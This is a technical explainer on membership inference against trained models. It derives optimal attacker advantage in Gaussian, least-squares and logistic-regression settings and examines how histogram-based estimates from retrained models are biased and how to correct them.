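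The white-box attack also knows every other training record, so this comparison favors it unfairly. Suri and colleagues therefore ran a black-box attack with the same knowledge on a smaller set of shopping records. It scored 0.737 and their white-box attack scored 0.791, which suggests that the parameters did help. But this difference doesn't establish a difference in total variation distance, because the black-box attack used only 100 reference models per record and may have fallen short of the best possible attack. The networks were also tiny, with as few as six hidden units, because computing the curvature takes a lot of computation. The derivation also assumes, among other things, that removing the target record leaves the curvature unchanged.

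The 2019 theorem is correct under its assumption, but it does not show that black-box access is enough for an ordinary neural network. The experiments of Suri and colleagues are too small to tell how much knowing the parameters helps an attacker on large networks. Jebreel and colleagues still give the older conclusion, that black-box attacks are nearly as effective as white-box ones, as a reason to study only black-box attacks. Their other reason is that attackers rarely have the parameters. That reason does not depend on the theorem, but it does not apply to models whose parameters anyone can download.

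## What is the optimal advantage in models that can be solved exactly?

For most models, the distributions P1 and P0 of what the attacker sees have no known formula. A few simple models do have formulas, which show how the optimal advantage depends on the amount of data, the number of parameters and what the attacker knows. All of these models assume that the features follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and in the simplest case the output is also normal.

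### Two normal distributions that differ only in spread

Suppose that a record's output has mean 0 whether or not the record is a member. Its standard deviation is σ1 for a member and σ0 for a non-member, with σ1 larger than σ0. The likelihood ratio at output o is

P1(o) / P0(o) = (σ0/σ1) · exp[(o²/2) · (1/σ0² − 1/σ1²)].

The ratio depends on o only through o² and rises with it, so the optimal adversary answers "member" when the output is far enough from zero in either direction. Setting the ratio to 1 and taking logarithms gives the two points ±α at which the curves cross:

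α² = σ0² · σ1² · ln(σ1²/σ0²) / (σ1² − σ0²).

Let Φ(t) be the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most t. A member's output falls outside ±α with probability 2[1 − Φ(α/σ1)], and a non-member's with probability 2[1 − Φ(α/σ0)]. Subtracting gives

optimal advantage = 2[Φ(α/σ0) − Φ(α/σ1)].

Only the ratio of the two standard deviations matters, because multiplying both by the same number multiplies α by it too.

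| σ1/σ0 | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

A one-sided cut-off on the unsquared output works best at α, where its advantage is half of these values (for example, 0.16 instead of 0.32 for a ratio of 2).

Yeom and colleagues had already derived the same formula for an attacker who knows the true response and looks at the model's error on it. The roles are reversed in their setting because an overfitted model makes smaller errors on members, so the attacker answers "member" when the error lies between the two crossing points. They write the result with the error function erf, which is equivalent because erf(t/√2) = 2Φ(t) − 1.

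An attacker who knows only the standard deviation of the training errors, which developers often publish, can answer "member" whenever a record's error is smaller than that standard deviation. If errors on new records are twice as spread out as training errors, this attack has an advantage of 0.30, close to the optimal 0.32. If they are ten times as spread out, its advantage is 0.60, while the optimum is 0.80. Its advantage can never exceed 0.68, because about 32% of members have errors larger than one standard deviation.

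### Least squares with more features than records

Tan and colleagues found a trained model that produces two such curves. Each record has D independent normal features with variance 1. The response is a weighted sum of the features plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. The true weights β are also random, with variance 1/D each, so the weighted sum has a variance of about 1.

The developer trains on n records and uses only the first p of the D features. If p is larger than n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. Minimum-norm least squares picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. The attacker is the blind adversary, and x₀ again stands for the record's features.

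As n, p and D grow with p/n approaching a constant γ above 1, the prediction follows a normal distribution with mean 0 in both cases. The variances are

σ1² = σ² + ‖x₀‖²/D for members, and

σ0² = (n/p) · [1/D + (1 + σ² − p/D)/(p − n − 1)] · ‖x₀,p‖² for non-members.

The symbol ‖x₀‖² stands for the sum of the record's squared features, and ‖x₀,p‖² for the same sum over the p features in use.

The variance of the members' predictions doesn't depend on p, the number of features the model uses, because the model reproduces every training response exactly, including its noise.

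The non-members' variance falls as p grows. The minimum-norm coefficients are a linear combination of the n training records' feature vectors, so they lie in an n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional feature space. Only about n/p of a new record's squared length lies in that subspace, and the rest contributes nothing to the prediction. With many more features than records, the model therefore predicts close to 0 for anyone it was not trained on. In the bracket, 1/D comes from the signal the model recovers, and the other term comes from label noise and the features the developer left out.

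For a typical record, the squared features average 1, so ‖x₀‖² = D and ‖x₀,p‖² = p. With n = 100, D = 3,000 and σ = 1, the formulas give the following values.

| Features used, p | Standard deviation for members | Standard deviation for non-members | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1.41 | 3.22 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.00 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 1.41 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
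| 3,000 | 1.41 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

At p = 120, the model's predictions on new records vary widely, so the attacker answers "member" when a prediction is near zero. At p = 200, the two curves coincide and the blind adversary learns nothing from the prediction. Above p = 200, the advantage rises with every added feature.

When D is much larger than p, the variance ratio σ1²/σ0² is almost exactly p/n − 1, whatever the noise level. The advantage therefore vanishes at two features per record, where the ratio is about 1. As p/n grows, the advantage slowly approaches 1, the limit that Tan and colleagues emphasise. An advantage of 0.80 requires a ratio of 10 between the standard deviations, and so about 101 features per record, while 0.97 requires about 10,000 features per record.

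### What the least-squares figures assume

These values apply only to an attacker who doesn't know the response. An attacker who knows it can recognise members by their zero error, so their advantage is 1 for every p above n, including p = 200, where the blind adversary's advantage is 0.

The attacker in the theorem also doesn't know the true coefficients. The accompanying simulations draw new coefficients in every trial, and the formulas average over them in the same way. In the experiment of Yeom and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker knows the population, which includes the coefficients because they determine how responses depend on features. An attacker with a large independent sample from the same population could estimate them well.

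The advantage can be much larger when the attacker knows the coefficients. A member's prediction then varies around the record's expected response with a standard deviation of 1, due to label noise. At p = 200, a non-member's prediction varies around a value near 0 with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The same normal approximation gives an advantage of 0.16 for a record whose expected response is 0, and 0.60 for one whose expected response is 2. The average over records is about 0.3, whereas the theorem gives 0.

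At p = 3,000, the average rises only from 0.67 to 0.68, but the values it averages range from 0.57 for an expected response of 0 to 0.90 for an expected response of 2. The average cannot fall in either case, because the coefficients are independent of the coin flip that decides membership.

Another limitation is that the model in this example predicts badly. Tan and colleagues give a formula for the mean squared error on new records, adapted from earlier work on least squares. With the numbers above, the error is 3.92 at p = 200, 2.15 at p = 1,000 and 2.001 at p = 3,000. Always predicting 0 would give an error of 2. A hundred records are too few to estimate 3,000 equally important coefficients, so the largest model memorises its training set and learns almost nothing else. The paper was motivated by the fact that very large models often predict well, but the model with an advantage of 0.67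 predicts no better than always predicting 0.

### Ridge regularisation

Ridge regularisation adds nλ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the training objective. This penalty discourages the model from fitting its training data too closely, and earlier researchers had proposed regularisation as a defence against membership inference. Tan and colleagues found that in their model, when p is much larger than n, a larger λ instead raises the blind adversary's advantage.

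The penalty shrinks all predictions, but it shrinks those for non-members proportionally more. The reason is visible in the limit of very large λ, where each fitted coefficient becomes proportional to the sum, over the training records, of that feature times the response. A non-member's prediction then contains only the chance overlaps between its features and those of the n training records, which give it a variance proportional to np. A member's prediction has the same kind of overlaps plus a term from its own response, which the model multiplies by ‖x₀,p‖², or about p, adding a variance proportional to p².

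Dividing p² + np by np gives a variance ratio of γ + 1. Without a penalty the ratio was γ − 1, and when D is much larger than p it rises steadily to γ + 1 as λ grows, so the most harm ridge can do here is to raise the ratio by 2.

| Features per record, γ | Advantage without ridge | Advantage as λ becomes very large |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The effect is therefore real but small for models with many features per record, which are the models the claim is about. Below γ = 2, increasing the ridge penalty first lowers the advantage to 0, because it brings the two curves together, and then raises it again. The published formula for the members' variance mistakenly has λ instead of 1 in its first bracket.

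### Dropping features or adding noise

The developer could lower the advantage by using fewer features, but the predictions would be worse. Adding random noise to the outputs has the same two effects, and Tan and colleagues show that both methods trade privacy against accuracy in essentially the same way.

This is because both methods increase the variance of the non-members' predictions. In this model, the error on new records is 1 + σ² plus that variance, minus 2n/D, and 2n/D does not depend on p. Reducing p from 3,000 to 1,000 raises the variance from 0.068 to 0.219. Keeping all 3,000 features and adding noise with a variance of 0.151 raises it by the same amount. Either way, the advantage is 0.49 and the error is 2.15.

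However, this calculation adds noise only to the predictions for non-members. To do this, the developer would have to check each query against the training set. A developer who can do that has better options, such as answering queries about a member with a model trained without that member.

If the developer adds the noise to every prediction, members' outputs spread out too. This hardly matters when the noise is small, and the advantage in the example is 0.50 instead of 0.49. It matters more when the developer wants to remove the advantage altogether. Noise with a variance of 1.93 makes the two curves identical if it is added only to non-members, but leaves an advantage of 0.16 if it is added to everyone, with the same loss of accuracy. Using 200 features reduces accuracy by about as much and brings the blind adversary's advantage to 0, so dropping features is better for this purpose than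 adding noise to every prediction.

### Logistic regression

Least squares is easy to solve for p above n because a member's prediction equals its response. Most models don't fit their data perfectly, so solving them requires knowing how far training moves a member's output towards its label. Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2023), in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, worked this out for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no responses.

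The model computes a weighted sum w of the features and converts it to a probability s(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) that the label y is 1. Training minimises the average logistic loss, ℓ(y, w) = ln(1 + e^w) − yw, plus a ridge penalty. Let v be the *leave-one-out output* for a record, meaning the weighted sum that the model would have produced if the developer had trained on the other n − 1 records only. In the limit of many records and many features, with their ratio fixed, the output for the same record as a member behaves like the value of w that minimises

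κ · ℓ(y, w) + ½ · (w − v)².

Mathematicians call this value the *proximal operator* of the function κℓ, applied to v. It is a compromise between leaving the output at v and fitting the label. The constant κ (the paper writes γ) sets how much the label counts, and it is the same for every record. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = v + κ · (y − s(w)),

so training moves the output towards the label by an amount proportional to the remaining error.

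Suppose κ = 2 and a record has label 1. If its leave-one-out output (the model's output when trained without the record) is 0, a probability of 0.50, training on the record raises the output to about 0.67 and the probability to 0.66. A leave-one-out output of −3, which is badly wrong, rises to about −1.4, while an output of 3, which is already a good prediction, rises only to about 3.09. Training on a record therefore changes its output most when the model would otherwise predict it badly.

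The same rule applies to squared loss. With ℓ = ½(y − w)², the minimum is at w = (v + κy)/(1 + κ), so training shrinks the error by a factor of 1 + κ. As κ tends to infinity, w tends to y, the perfect fit given by minimum-norm least squares.

The rule turns the non-member distribution into the member distribution, which is all that the optimal advantage requires. A non-member's output follows a normal distribution with some mean μ, which depends on the record, and standard deviation τ. An output of z for a member must have come from the leave-one-out output v(z) = z + κ(s(z) − y). The member density at z is therefore the normal density at v(z), multiplied by the derivative of v, which is 1 + κ · s(z) · (1 − s(z)). Writing φ for the standard normal density, the optimal advantage for the record is

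(1/τ) ∫ max{φ((v(z) − μ)/τ) · [1 + κ · s(z) · (1 − s(z))] − φ((z − μ)/τ), 0} dz.

The optimal advantage is the total variation distance between the members' and non-members' output distributions, which is the integral of the positive differences between their densities. With κ = 2, μ = 0, τ = 1 and label 1, the integrand is positive for outputs above 0.065. About 82% of members' outputs and 47% of non-members' outputs exceed this threshold, and the difference before rounding gives an advantage of 0.34.

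The formula has to be evaluated numerically, because κ, τ and the constant that determines μ come from a system of six equations with no closed-form solution in general. The result holds only in the limit and assumes normal features and a unique solution to the equations. Even so, histograms from models trained on 500 records match it closely. The attacker is stronger than in the least-squares theorem, because the label and the true coefficients are both fixed and known. The resulting advantage is therefore closer to the optimal advantage in the game Yeom and colleagues defined, except that the attacker makes only one query.

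The 2023 paper by Tan and colleagues also proves that, for any fixed ridge penalty, the advantage tends to 1 as the number of features per record grows. This holds for a wide range of feature distributions, even if the attacker uses the same cut-off on the loss for every record.

One of these distributions addresses the weakness of the least-squares example, where the largest model predicted no better than a constant. It has a small group of d informative features and a long tail of weak features that are unrelated to the label. The model can use the weak features to memorise individual training labels without much harm to its predictions for new records. The theorem states that the error falls as the tail grows, but the proof covers only a very strong penalty, whereas the advantage tends to 1 under a fixed penalty. To study both under the same penalty, the paper solves the equations numerically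 with the penalty that minimises the test error. In these solutions, the test error falls and the advantage rises as the tail grows, so a model can leak more while predicting better.

### Least squares with more records than features

When there are fewer features than records, least squares has a unique solution and no longer fits the training data perfectly. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, derive the loss distributions in this case for one fixed record with known features and response. The attacker sees the loss.

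The record's *leverage* h measures how unusual its features are. It is the squared distance of the features from the population mean, adjusted for the features' variances and correlations, and it is about p for a typical record. The record's *structural error* ε is the difference between its response and the response that the true coefficients would predict, so more training data does not reduce this error.

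If the developer trains without the record, the model's error on it is ε plus an estimation error that depends on the other records. When n − p is large, the total is close to a normal variable with mean ε and variance σ²h/(n − p). If the developer trains on the record, the error is smaller by the factor

c = (n − p) / (n − p + h).

This is the shrinkage of the proximal rule for squared loss with κ = h/(n − p), so here the pull of the label depends on the record's leverage. Let F(t) be the probability that a non-member's loss is at most t. A member's loss is c² times as large in distribution, so an attacker who answers "member" to losses up to t has an advantage of

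F(t/c²) − F(t),

and the optimal advantage is the largest value of this over t.

When n = 1,000, p = 100 and σ = 1, a record with typical leverage has h = 100. The factor c is then 0.9, and a non-member's error has a standard deviation of 1/3.

| Structural error ε | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.37 |

If the record has ε = 2 and twice the typical leverage, the advantage rises from 0.25 to 0.34. So the people most at risk have unusual features and a response that those features don't explain. Even in this simple model, the risk varies severalfold between people in the same data set.

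Dorseuil and colleagues also compute the average difference between the loss on the record as a non-member and as a member. For large n − p, it is about 2ε²h/(n − p), which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They take this as confirmation that the risk to each person diminishes as the data set grows. The advantage does diminish, but usually more slowly, because more data also makes the non-member's error less variable and so makes a small shift easier to detect. Measured in standard deviations, the shift is (|ε|/σ) · √(h/(n − p)), so for a record with a clear structural error the advantage falls only in proportion to 1/√n. If n − p grows a hundredfold in the example, the average loss difference for the record with ε = 2 falls by a factor of about 100, while its advantage falls by a factor of about 10, from 0.25 to 0.03.

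When the structural error is large compared with the spread of the non-member's error, the likelihood ratio does not always fall as the loss rises, contrary to the paper's claim. A cut-off on the loss is then not optimal at every false positive rate. For the record with ε = 2, the ratio is about 2.9 when the model's error is 0.95, but only 1.1 when the error is 0. An almost perfect prediction is so unlikely for this record, whether or not it is a member, that it is weaker evidence of membership than a moderately good one. The paper's mistake affects only attacks with false positive rates below about one in a thousand. The ratio stays above 1 for every loss below the best cut-off, so the optimal advantage is unchanged.

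## How is the advantage estimated from histograms of retrained models?

When P1 and P0 have no known formula, Tan and colleagues estimate the optimal advantage by simulation. They train thousands of models with a target record and thousands without it, then compare histograms of the two sets of outputs. This works for any model that takes little compute to retrain, as long as fresh data from the population are available. The main risk is that with too few models, the estimate can be far too high, because chance differences between the histograms look like a membership signal.

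### The procedure

1. Draw a target record and hold its features x₀ fixed.
2. For a non-member run, draw a fresh training set of n records, train the model and write down its prediction for x₀.
3. For a member run, draw a training set in the same way, replace one of its rows with the target and its response, train the model and write down its prediction for x₀.
4. Do N runs of each kind.
5. Divide the interval between the smallest and the largest of the 2N predictions into K equal bins. For each bin, compute the share of member predictions and the share of non-member predictions that fall in it.
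6. In every bin where the member share is larger, subtract the non-member share from it. Add up these differences.
7. Repeat with new targets and average the results.

The sum in step 6 is the total variation distance between the two histograms. It is a *plug-in estimate* because it treats the estimated distributions as if they were the true ones. Each target needs its own pair of histograms, since pooling predictions for different targets can cancel out the differences between the two distributions.

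The attacker does not know whatever the procedure redraws in every run, such as the true coefficients in the least-squares experiments. Koskela and Mohammadi (2024), in *Auditing Differential Privacy Guarantees Using Density Estimation*, build similar histograms but keep the other training records the same in every run, so only the training randomness varies. They therefore measure the risk to one record within a fixed data set.

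### Settings and agreement with the formulas

Tan and colleagues checked their formula for minimum-norm least squares using the values from the earlier examples (n = 100, D = 3,000 and σ = 1). They trained 100,000 models for each histogram, used 150 bins and averaged over 20 targets. Each point on the resulting curve therefore took 4 million fits, which ordinary processors could handle because each fit involved only 100 records.

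The formula holds in the limit of many records and features, but the estimates agreed with it very closely even for 100 records. In a similar check of the ridge formula, with 50,000 models per histogram, the advantage rose with a stronger penalty, as predicted. Tan and colleagues also plotted histograms of 20,000 predictions each, from models with n = 400 and D = 20,000, next to the predicted normal curves.

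They then applied the procedure to three settings for which they had no formula.

- **Latent features.** Each record has 20 hidden features that determine its response, apart from noise. The model sees p noisy measurements of them and trains on 200 records.
- **Time series.** A hospital measures a patient's blood glucose at 128 of 1,024 possible times and fits a curve made of p cosine waves. The attacker wants to know whether the patient visited at a particular time. The measurements contain no noise.
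- **Random ReLU features.** The response depends linearly on 5,000 hidden features, plus noise. The model sees p random weighted sums of them, with negative values set to zero, and trains on 100 records.

In all three, the estimated advantage rose with p once p was well above the number of training records. In the time-series experiment, as Tan and colleagues describe it, a non-member run has a one in eight chance (128/1,024) of including the target time. The model's prediction is then the same as in a member run, so the advantage cannot exceed 0.875 unless their code excludes such runs.

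### An example with four bins

For the least-squares model with p = 500, the formula gives a standard deviation of 1.41 for members' predictions and 0.70 for non-members'. The optimal advantage is 0.326. Suppose 1,000 runs of each kind produce these counts.

| Prediction | Member runs | Non-member runs | Difference in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | 251 | 70 | +0.181 |
| −1 to 0 | 258 | 431 | −0.173 |
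| 0 to 1 | 262 | 418 | −0.156 |
| Above 1 | 229 | 81 | +0.148 |

The positive differences add up to 0.329, which is the estimated advantage.

### Binning can only lower the distance

The distance between the binned distributions is at most the distance between the original ones, by the data-processing rule. Koskela and Mohammadi prove this for a wider family of distances. They also point out that an attack with a single threshold amounts to a two-bin histogram, and that splitting every bin in half never lowers the true binned distance.

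Binning lowers the distance only in bins where the two curves cross. At p = 500, they cross at about ±0.96. Edges at −1 and 1 are close to these points, so four bins with edges at −1, 0 and 1 give a distance of 0.325, compared with the full 0.326. With edges at −2, 0 and 2, the distance would be 0.15, and with a single edge at 0 it would be 0.

Grouping the predictions into 150 bins lowers the estimated advantage only slightly. At p = 3,000, where the non-member curve is narrowest, the predictions span about 12 units, so each bin is about 0.08 wide. The two bins that contain the crossing points then reduce an advantage of 0.67 by at most about 0.003.

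However, if the grid runs from the smallest prediction to the largest, one extreme value widens every bin. If all the predictions but one were between −6 and 6 and the last were 1,000, the bins would be 6.7 wide and two of them would hold everything except the outlier. Least squares can produce extreme predictions when p barely exceeds n. Koskela and Mohammadi avoid this by fixing the range of the grid in advance and letting its first and last bins extend to infinity.

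### Sampling noise raises the estimate

If a target's predictions have the same distribution whether or not it is a member, the true advantage is 0. The two histograms will still differ by chance, and step 6 adds up only the differences that favour "member", so the estimate is almost always above 0.

Tan and colleagues do not analyse this error, but its size is easy to derive. If a bin has true probability p_k, the share of N runs that falls in it has variance p_k(1 − p_k)/N. The difference between two such shares has twice that variance. With enough runs per bin, the difference is close to normal, and a normal variable with mean 0 and variance v has an average absolute value of √(2v/π). The total variation distance is half the sum of these absolute differences, so

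expected false advantage ≈ the sum over bins of √(p_k(1 − p_k)/(πN)) ≤ √(K/(πN)).

The bound is nearly exact when all bins are equally likely.

| Models per histogram, N | 10 bins | 150 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.080 | 0.309 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 50,000 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.022 |

The false advantage is somewhat smaller for normally distributed predictions, because many of the bins lie in the tails and are almost empty. With the settings of Tan and colleagues, it is about 0.016. The procedure should therefore return about this value at p = 200, where their formula gives an advantage of 0.

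The bias mostly disappears when the two distributions are far apart. Random errors bias the estimate only in bins where they can reverse the sign of the difference. In a bin where the true difference is much larger than the noise, they raise the estimate as often as they lower it. In the four-bin example, each true difference is about ten times its standard error, so the bias is negligible. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) illustrates the extreme case of two distributions that don't overlap, for which the estimate is exactly 1 with any number of samples.

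The rise in advantage that Tan and colleagues found is therefore not an artefact of their method. Their estimates are least reliable near the bottom of the curve, where an error of 0.016 is larger than the advantage itself. At large p, the small remaining error comes mainly from binning.

On average, the plug-in estimate is at least the true binned distance, whatever the two distributions are. This is because step 6 applies the convex function max(d, 0) to each difference d, and random errors in d can only raise the average of that function. *Distributed clustering in partially overlapping feature spaces* (2025) quotes a bound of ½√(K/N) on the expected total variation distance between a single histogram, with K bins and N models, and the true binned distribution. Both histograms have this error, so the estimated advantage is off by at most √(K/N) on average, or 0.039 with 150 bins and 100,000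 models.

The procedure needs bins because two continuous predictions practically never coincide. Without bins, the two samples would have no value in common, and the estimate would be 1 even if the true advantage were 0. Very fine bins have nearly the same effect, so a reported advantage near 1 is little evidence of a large true advantage if most bins hold at most one prediction.

In their 2023 paper on logistic regression, Tan and colleagues trained only 500 models for each histogram. They used the histograms to check the shape of the predicted curves for four records, but computed the advantage from the formula. With 150 bins, the plug-in estimate could have been as high as 0.3 for a record with no true advantage.

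### Error bars across targets do not reveal the bias

Tan and colleagues report the standard error of the average over 20 targets, which reflects how much the estimates differ between targets. The bias raises all the estimates by about the same amount, so it has little effect on the standard error.

Suppose again that the true advantage is 0 for every target. The plug-in estimate for one target then has a standard deviation of about 0.43/√N, or 0.0013 with 100,000 models per histogram, and the mean over 20 targets has a standard error of 0.0003. The published result would be 0.016 ± 0.0003, so the error would be about fifty times larger than the error bar.

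More targets would not lower the bias. With the same 4 million fits spread over 2,000 targets, and 1,000 models per histogram, the part of the standard error from sampling noise would still be 0.0003, but the false advantage could reach 0.22. Lowering the bias requires training more models per target, using fewer bins or changing the estimate.

### Choosing the bins on one half of the runs

The bias arises because the estimate uses the same runs to choose the "member" bins and to score them. A bin that happens to contain too many member predictions is more likely to be chosen, and its excess then raises the score.

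The remedy is to choose the bins on one half of the runs and score them on the other half. Suppose the runs in the four-bin example divide as follows.

| Prediction | Members, first half | Non-members, first half | Members, second half | Non-members, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | 120 | 37 | 131 | 33 |
| −1 to 0 | 131 | 214 | 127 | 217 |
| 0 to 1 | 133 | 208 | 129 | 210 |
| Above 1 | 116 | 41 | 113 | 40 |

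The first half selects the two outer bins. In the second half, 244 of 500 member predictions and 73 of 500 non-member predictions fall in them, so the estimated advantage is 0.488 − 0.146 = 0.342.

The chosen bins define a fixed attack, and the second half gives unbiased estimates of its true and false positive rates. Their difference is therefore an unbiased estimate of the attack's advantage, which is at most the optimal advantage. If members and non-members have the same distribution, the expected value of this estimate is exactly 0. One can also swap the halves and average the two results. In this example both halves select the same bins, so the average is 0.329, the same as before.

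The drawback is that noise in the first half can lead to choosing the wrong bins. Suppose a bin truly contains 1.2% of member predictions and 0.8% of non-member predictions. With 250 runs of each kind in the first half, the expected counts are 3 and 2, and the member count is larger only about 59% of the time. With many thin bins and few runs, the estimate can therefore fall well below the optimal advantage. On average, though, this error can only lower the estimate, so the result is still a valid estimate of a lower bound. Averaging over many targets also becomes useful, because the remaining noise has zero mean and cancels out.

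### Confidence intervals

When the attack is fixed in advance, the two counts in the second half follow binomial distributions. The standard error of the advantage is

√(TPR(1 − TPR)/M + FPR(1 − FPR)/M),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and M is the number of runs of each kind in that half. In the example, M is 500 and the standard error is 0.027. A 95% interval for the attack's advantage runs from 0.29 to 0.40. Only the lower end also holds for the optimal advantage, since a better attack may exist.

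Michel and Näf (2020) turn this into a general method in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*. They take any rule for telling two samples apart, learned on separate data, and subtract a multiple of the standard error from its estimated advantage. For 95% confidence the multiple is 1.645, which gives 0.342 − 1.645 × 0.027 = 0.30 in the example. In large samples, this lower bound exceeds the true total variation distance at most 5% of the time. For rates close to 0 or 1, where the normal approximation is poor, auditors often use exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) intervals for the two rates.

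The best cut-off for detecting a difference between two distributions may not be equal likelihood. One example compares 10,000 points drawn from a normal distribution in 12 dimensions with 10,000 from a mixture that was 99% the same distribution and 1% a shifted copy of it. The true total variation distance is just under 0.01. A classifier that assigned points to the second sample whenever it gave this a probability above 0.5 was right slightly less often than chance. With the cut-off raised to 0.7, it flagged 75 points from the second sample and 13 from the first. That advantage is only 0.006, but chance would produce it less than once in a thousand times.

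The higher cut-off works because its standard error is only about 0.001, compared with 0.007 at the usual cut-off. The error is smaller because a rule that flags almost nothing has little noise in either rate. This matters for membership inference when a model's output reveals little in most runs but a lot in a few.

A different kind of interval covers the binned distance itself. A result that Koskela and Mohammadi use states that a histogram with K bins is within ε of the truth, in total variation distance and with probability 1 − δ, if

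N ≥ max{K/ε², (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ)}.

For 10 bins, 10,000 models and 99% confidence, ε is about 0.033. Koskela and Mohammadi apply this margin directly to the estimated distance, although both histograms have errors. The safe margin is therefore 2ε, or about 0.065, which is consistent with another lemma in their paper.

These margins are very cautious. One of the paper's tests compared a normal distribution with a mixture of two normal distributions, using a million samples from each and 20 bins. The estimate was 0.2256 and the true distance is 0.2261, so the error was 0.0005, while the formula gives a margin of 0.0045 for each histogram.

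### Comparing the estimate with shuffled labels

A permutation baseline shows what the procedure returns when a target's membership has no effect on the prediction. It pools the 2N predictions for the target, randomly labels N of them "member" and the other N "non-member", and recomputes the plug-in estimate with the same bins. Over a thousand such shuffles, the share that produce an estimate at least as large as the real one is a p-value for the hypothesis of no effect.

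In the four-bin example, shuffling would give about 0.030 on average, far below the observed 0.329. With 500 models per histogram and 150 bins, an estimate of 0.3 from the unshuffled data would be close to the estimates from shuffled data.

Subtracting the shuffled average from the estimate overcorrects when the advantage is large, because the bias is then negligible. In the example, it would give 0.30, which is further from the true 0.326 than the uncorrected estimate. The shuffled baseline is useful for testing whether the advantage is above 0, but sample splitting is better for estimating its size.

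The statistical theory of this test predates its use in machine learning. Biau and Györfi (2005), in *On the asymptotic properties of a nonparametric L1-test statistic of homogeneity*, study a test that rejects the hypothesis that two samples come from the same distribution when the summed absolute difference between their histograms exceeds a threshold. This sum is twice the plug-in estimate of the advantage.

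### Fewer bins, or fitted curves

Wider bins reduce the false advantage that noise creates, but they may hide a real difference. A standard rule sets the bin width to about 3.5 standard deviations divided by the cube root of N. For normal predictions with equal spread, this gives about 120 bins with 100,000 models, close to the 150 that Tan and colleagues chose. With 500 models it gives only about 15 bins, and the false advantage would still be about 0.085.

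Koskela and Mohammadi prove that with bins of this kind, and smooth enough curves, the expected error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many models.

The method was tested on a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits. For each target image, 10,000 models were trained with the image and 10,000 without it, with noise added during training to protect privacy. Their losses on the target were then sorted into 10 bins. For one target, the losses were close to normally distributed, and a method that assumes normal distributions did almost as well as the histograms. For another, the losses were skewed, and the histograms detected more of the difference between models trained with and without the target.

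Assuming a shape for the curves greatly reduces the number of models needed, if the assumption is right. If the predictions are normal with mean 0, one can estimate the two standard deviations and put them into the formula for the optimal advantage. With 500 models of each kind and identical distributions, the estimated standard deviations differ by about 3.6% on average, which produces a false advantage of about 0.017. The histogram method with 150 bins needs about 100,000 models of each kind to do as well. But if the assumed shape is wrong, the estimate can be too high or too low, and training more models doesn't remove the error. Attacks that train only a few shadow models often rely on the same assumption.

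### How accurate can any estimate be?

With a fixed number of bins, the plug-in estimate converges to the binned distance as N grows. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) gives the standard result that about K/ε² samples are enough to learn a distribution over K values to within a distance of ε. With 150 bins, on the order of 1.5 million models per histogram are therefore enough for an accuracy of 0.01.

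*Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) compares the plug-in estimate with the best possible estimate in the worst case over all pairs of distributions on K values. The plug-in estimate has a typical error of order √(K/N), and the best possible estimate has an error of order √(K/(N ln N)). The best method with N models is therefore about as accurate as the plug-in method with N ln N models. For N = 100,000, this is a factor of 11.5 in the number of models, up to constant factors that the theory does not determine.

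The improved estimate reduces the bias caused by the kink in |p − q| at p = q. It uses one part of the data to decide, for each bin, whether p and q are clearly different. It keeps the plug-in difference in bins where they are, and in the other bins it replaces |p − q| with a polynomial that is close to it over the plausible range and can be estimated without bias from the rest of the data. The gain is limited because no method can reduce the worst-case error below the order of √(K/(N ln N)).

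For continuous outputs without bins, no method can guarantee a useful estimate of the advantage. Jiao and colleagues cite an older theorem about the smallest error rate any classifier can reach when telling two distributions apart. For every sample size and every method of estimating this rate, there is some pair of distributions for which the estimate is off by almost ¼ or more on average. The optimal advantage is 1 minus twice this rate, so the estimated advantage is off by almost ½ or more on average. Always answering 0.5, without training any models, is never off by more than ½.

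The theorem relies on distributions with very fine structure, which can occur in practice. Suppose the responses are blood pressures in whole numbers. Least squares with more features than records reproduces its training responses exactly, so its predictions for members are whole numbers, apart from tiny numerical errors. Its predictions for other people almost never are. An attacker who checks whether a prediction is a whole number, within numerical error, has an advantage close to 1, while a histogram with bins several units wide may show only a modest difference between members and non-members, however many models are retrained.

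Retraining can therefore give a lower bound on the advantage without any assumption about the shape of the curves. An upper bound requires the curves to be smooth on the scale of the bins, which must be assumed or known from theory, as in the Gaussian models.

### Outputs with many dimensions

In all of these examples, the attacker sees a single number. But a classifier may return ten probabilities, and an attacker with the parameters may see millions of numbers. Histograms don't work in these cases because the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 have nine free dimensions, so ten bins per dimension make a billion bins. Tan and colleagues had about 670 models per bin in each histogram, and matching that with a billion bins would take about 670 billion models per histogram. With a realistic number of models, nearly every output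 would fall in its own bin, and the plug-in estimate would be close to 1 for any model.

One option is to reduce the output to one number, such as the loss on the target, and build the histograms from that. The advantage of an attacker who sees only this number is at most that of an attacker who sees the full output.

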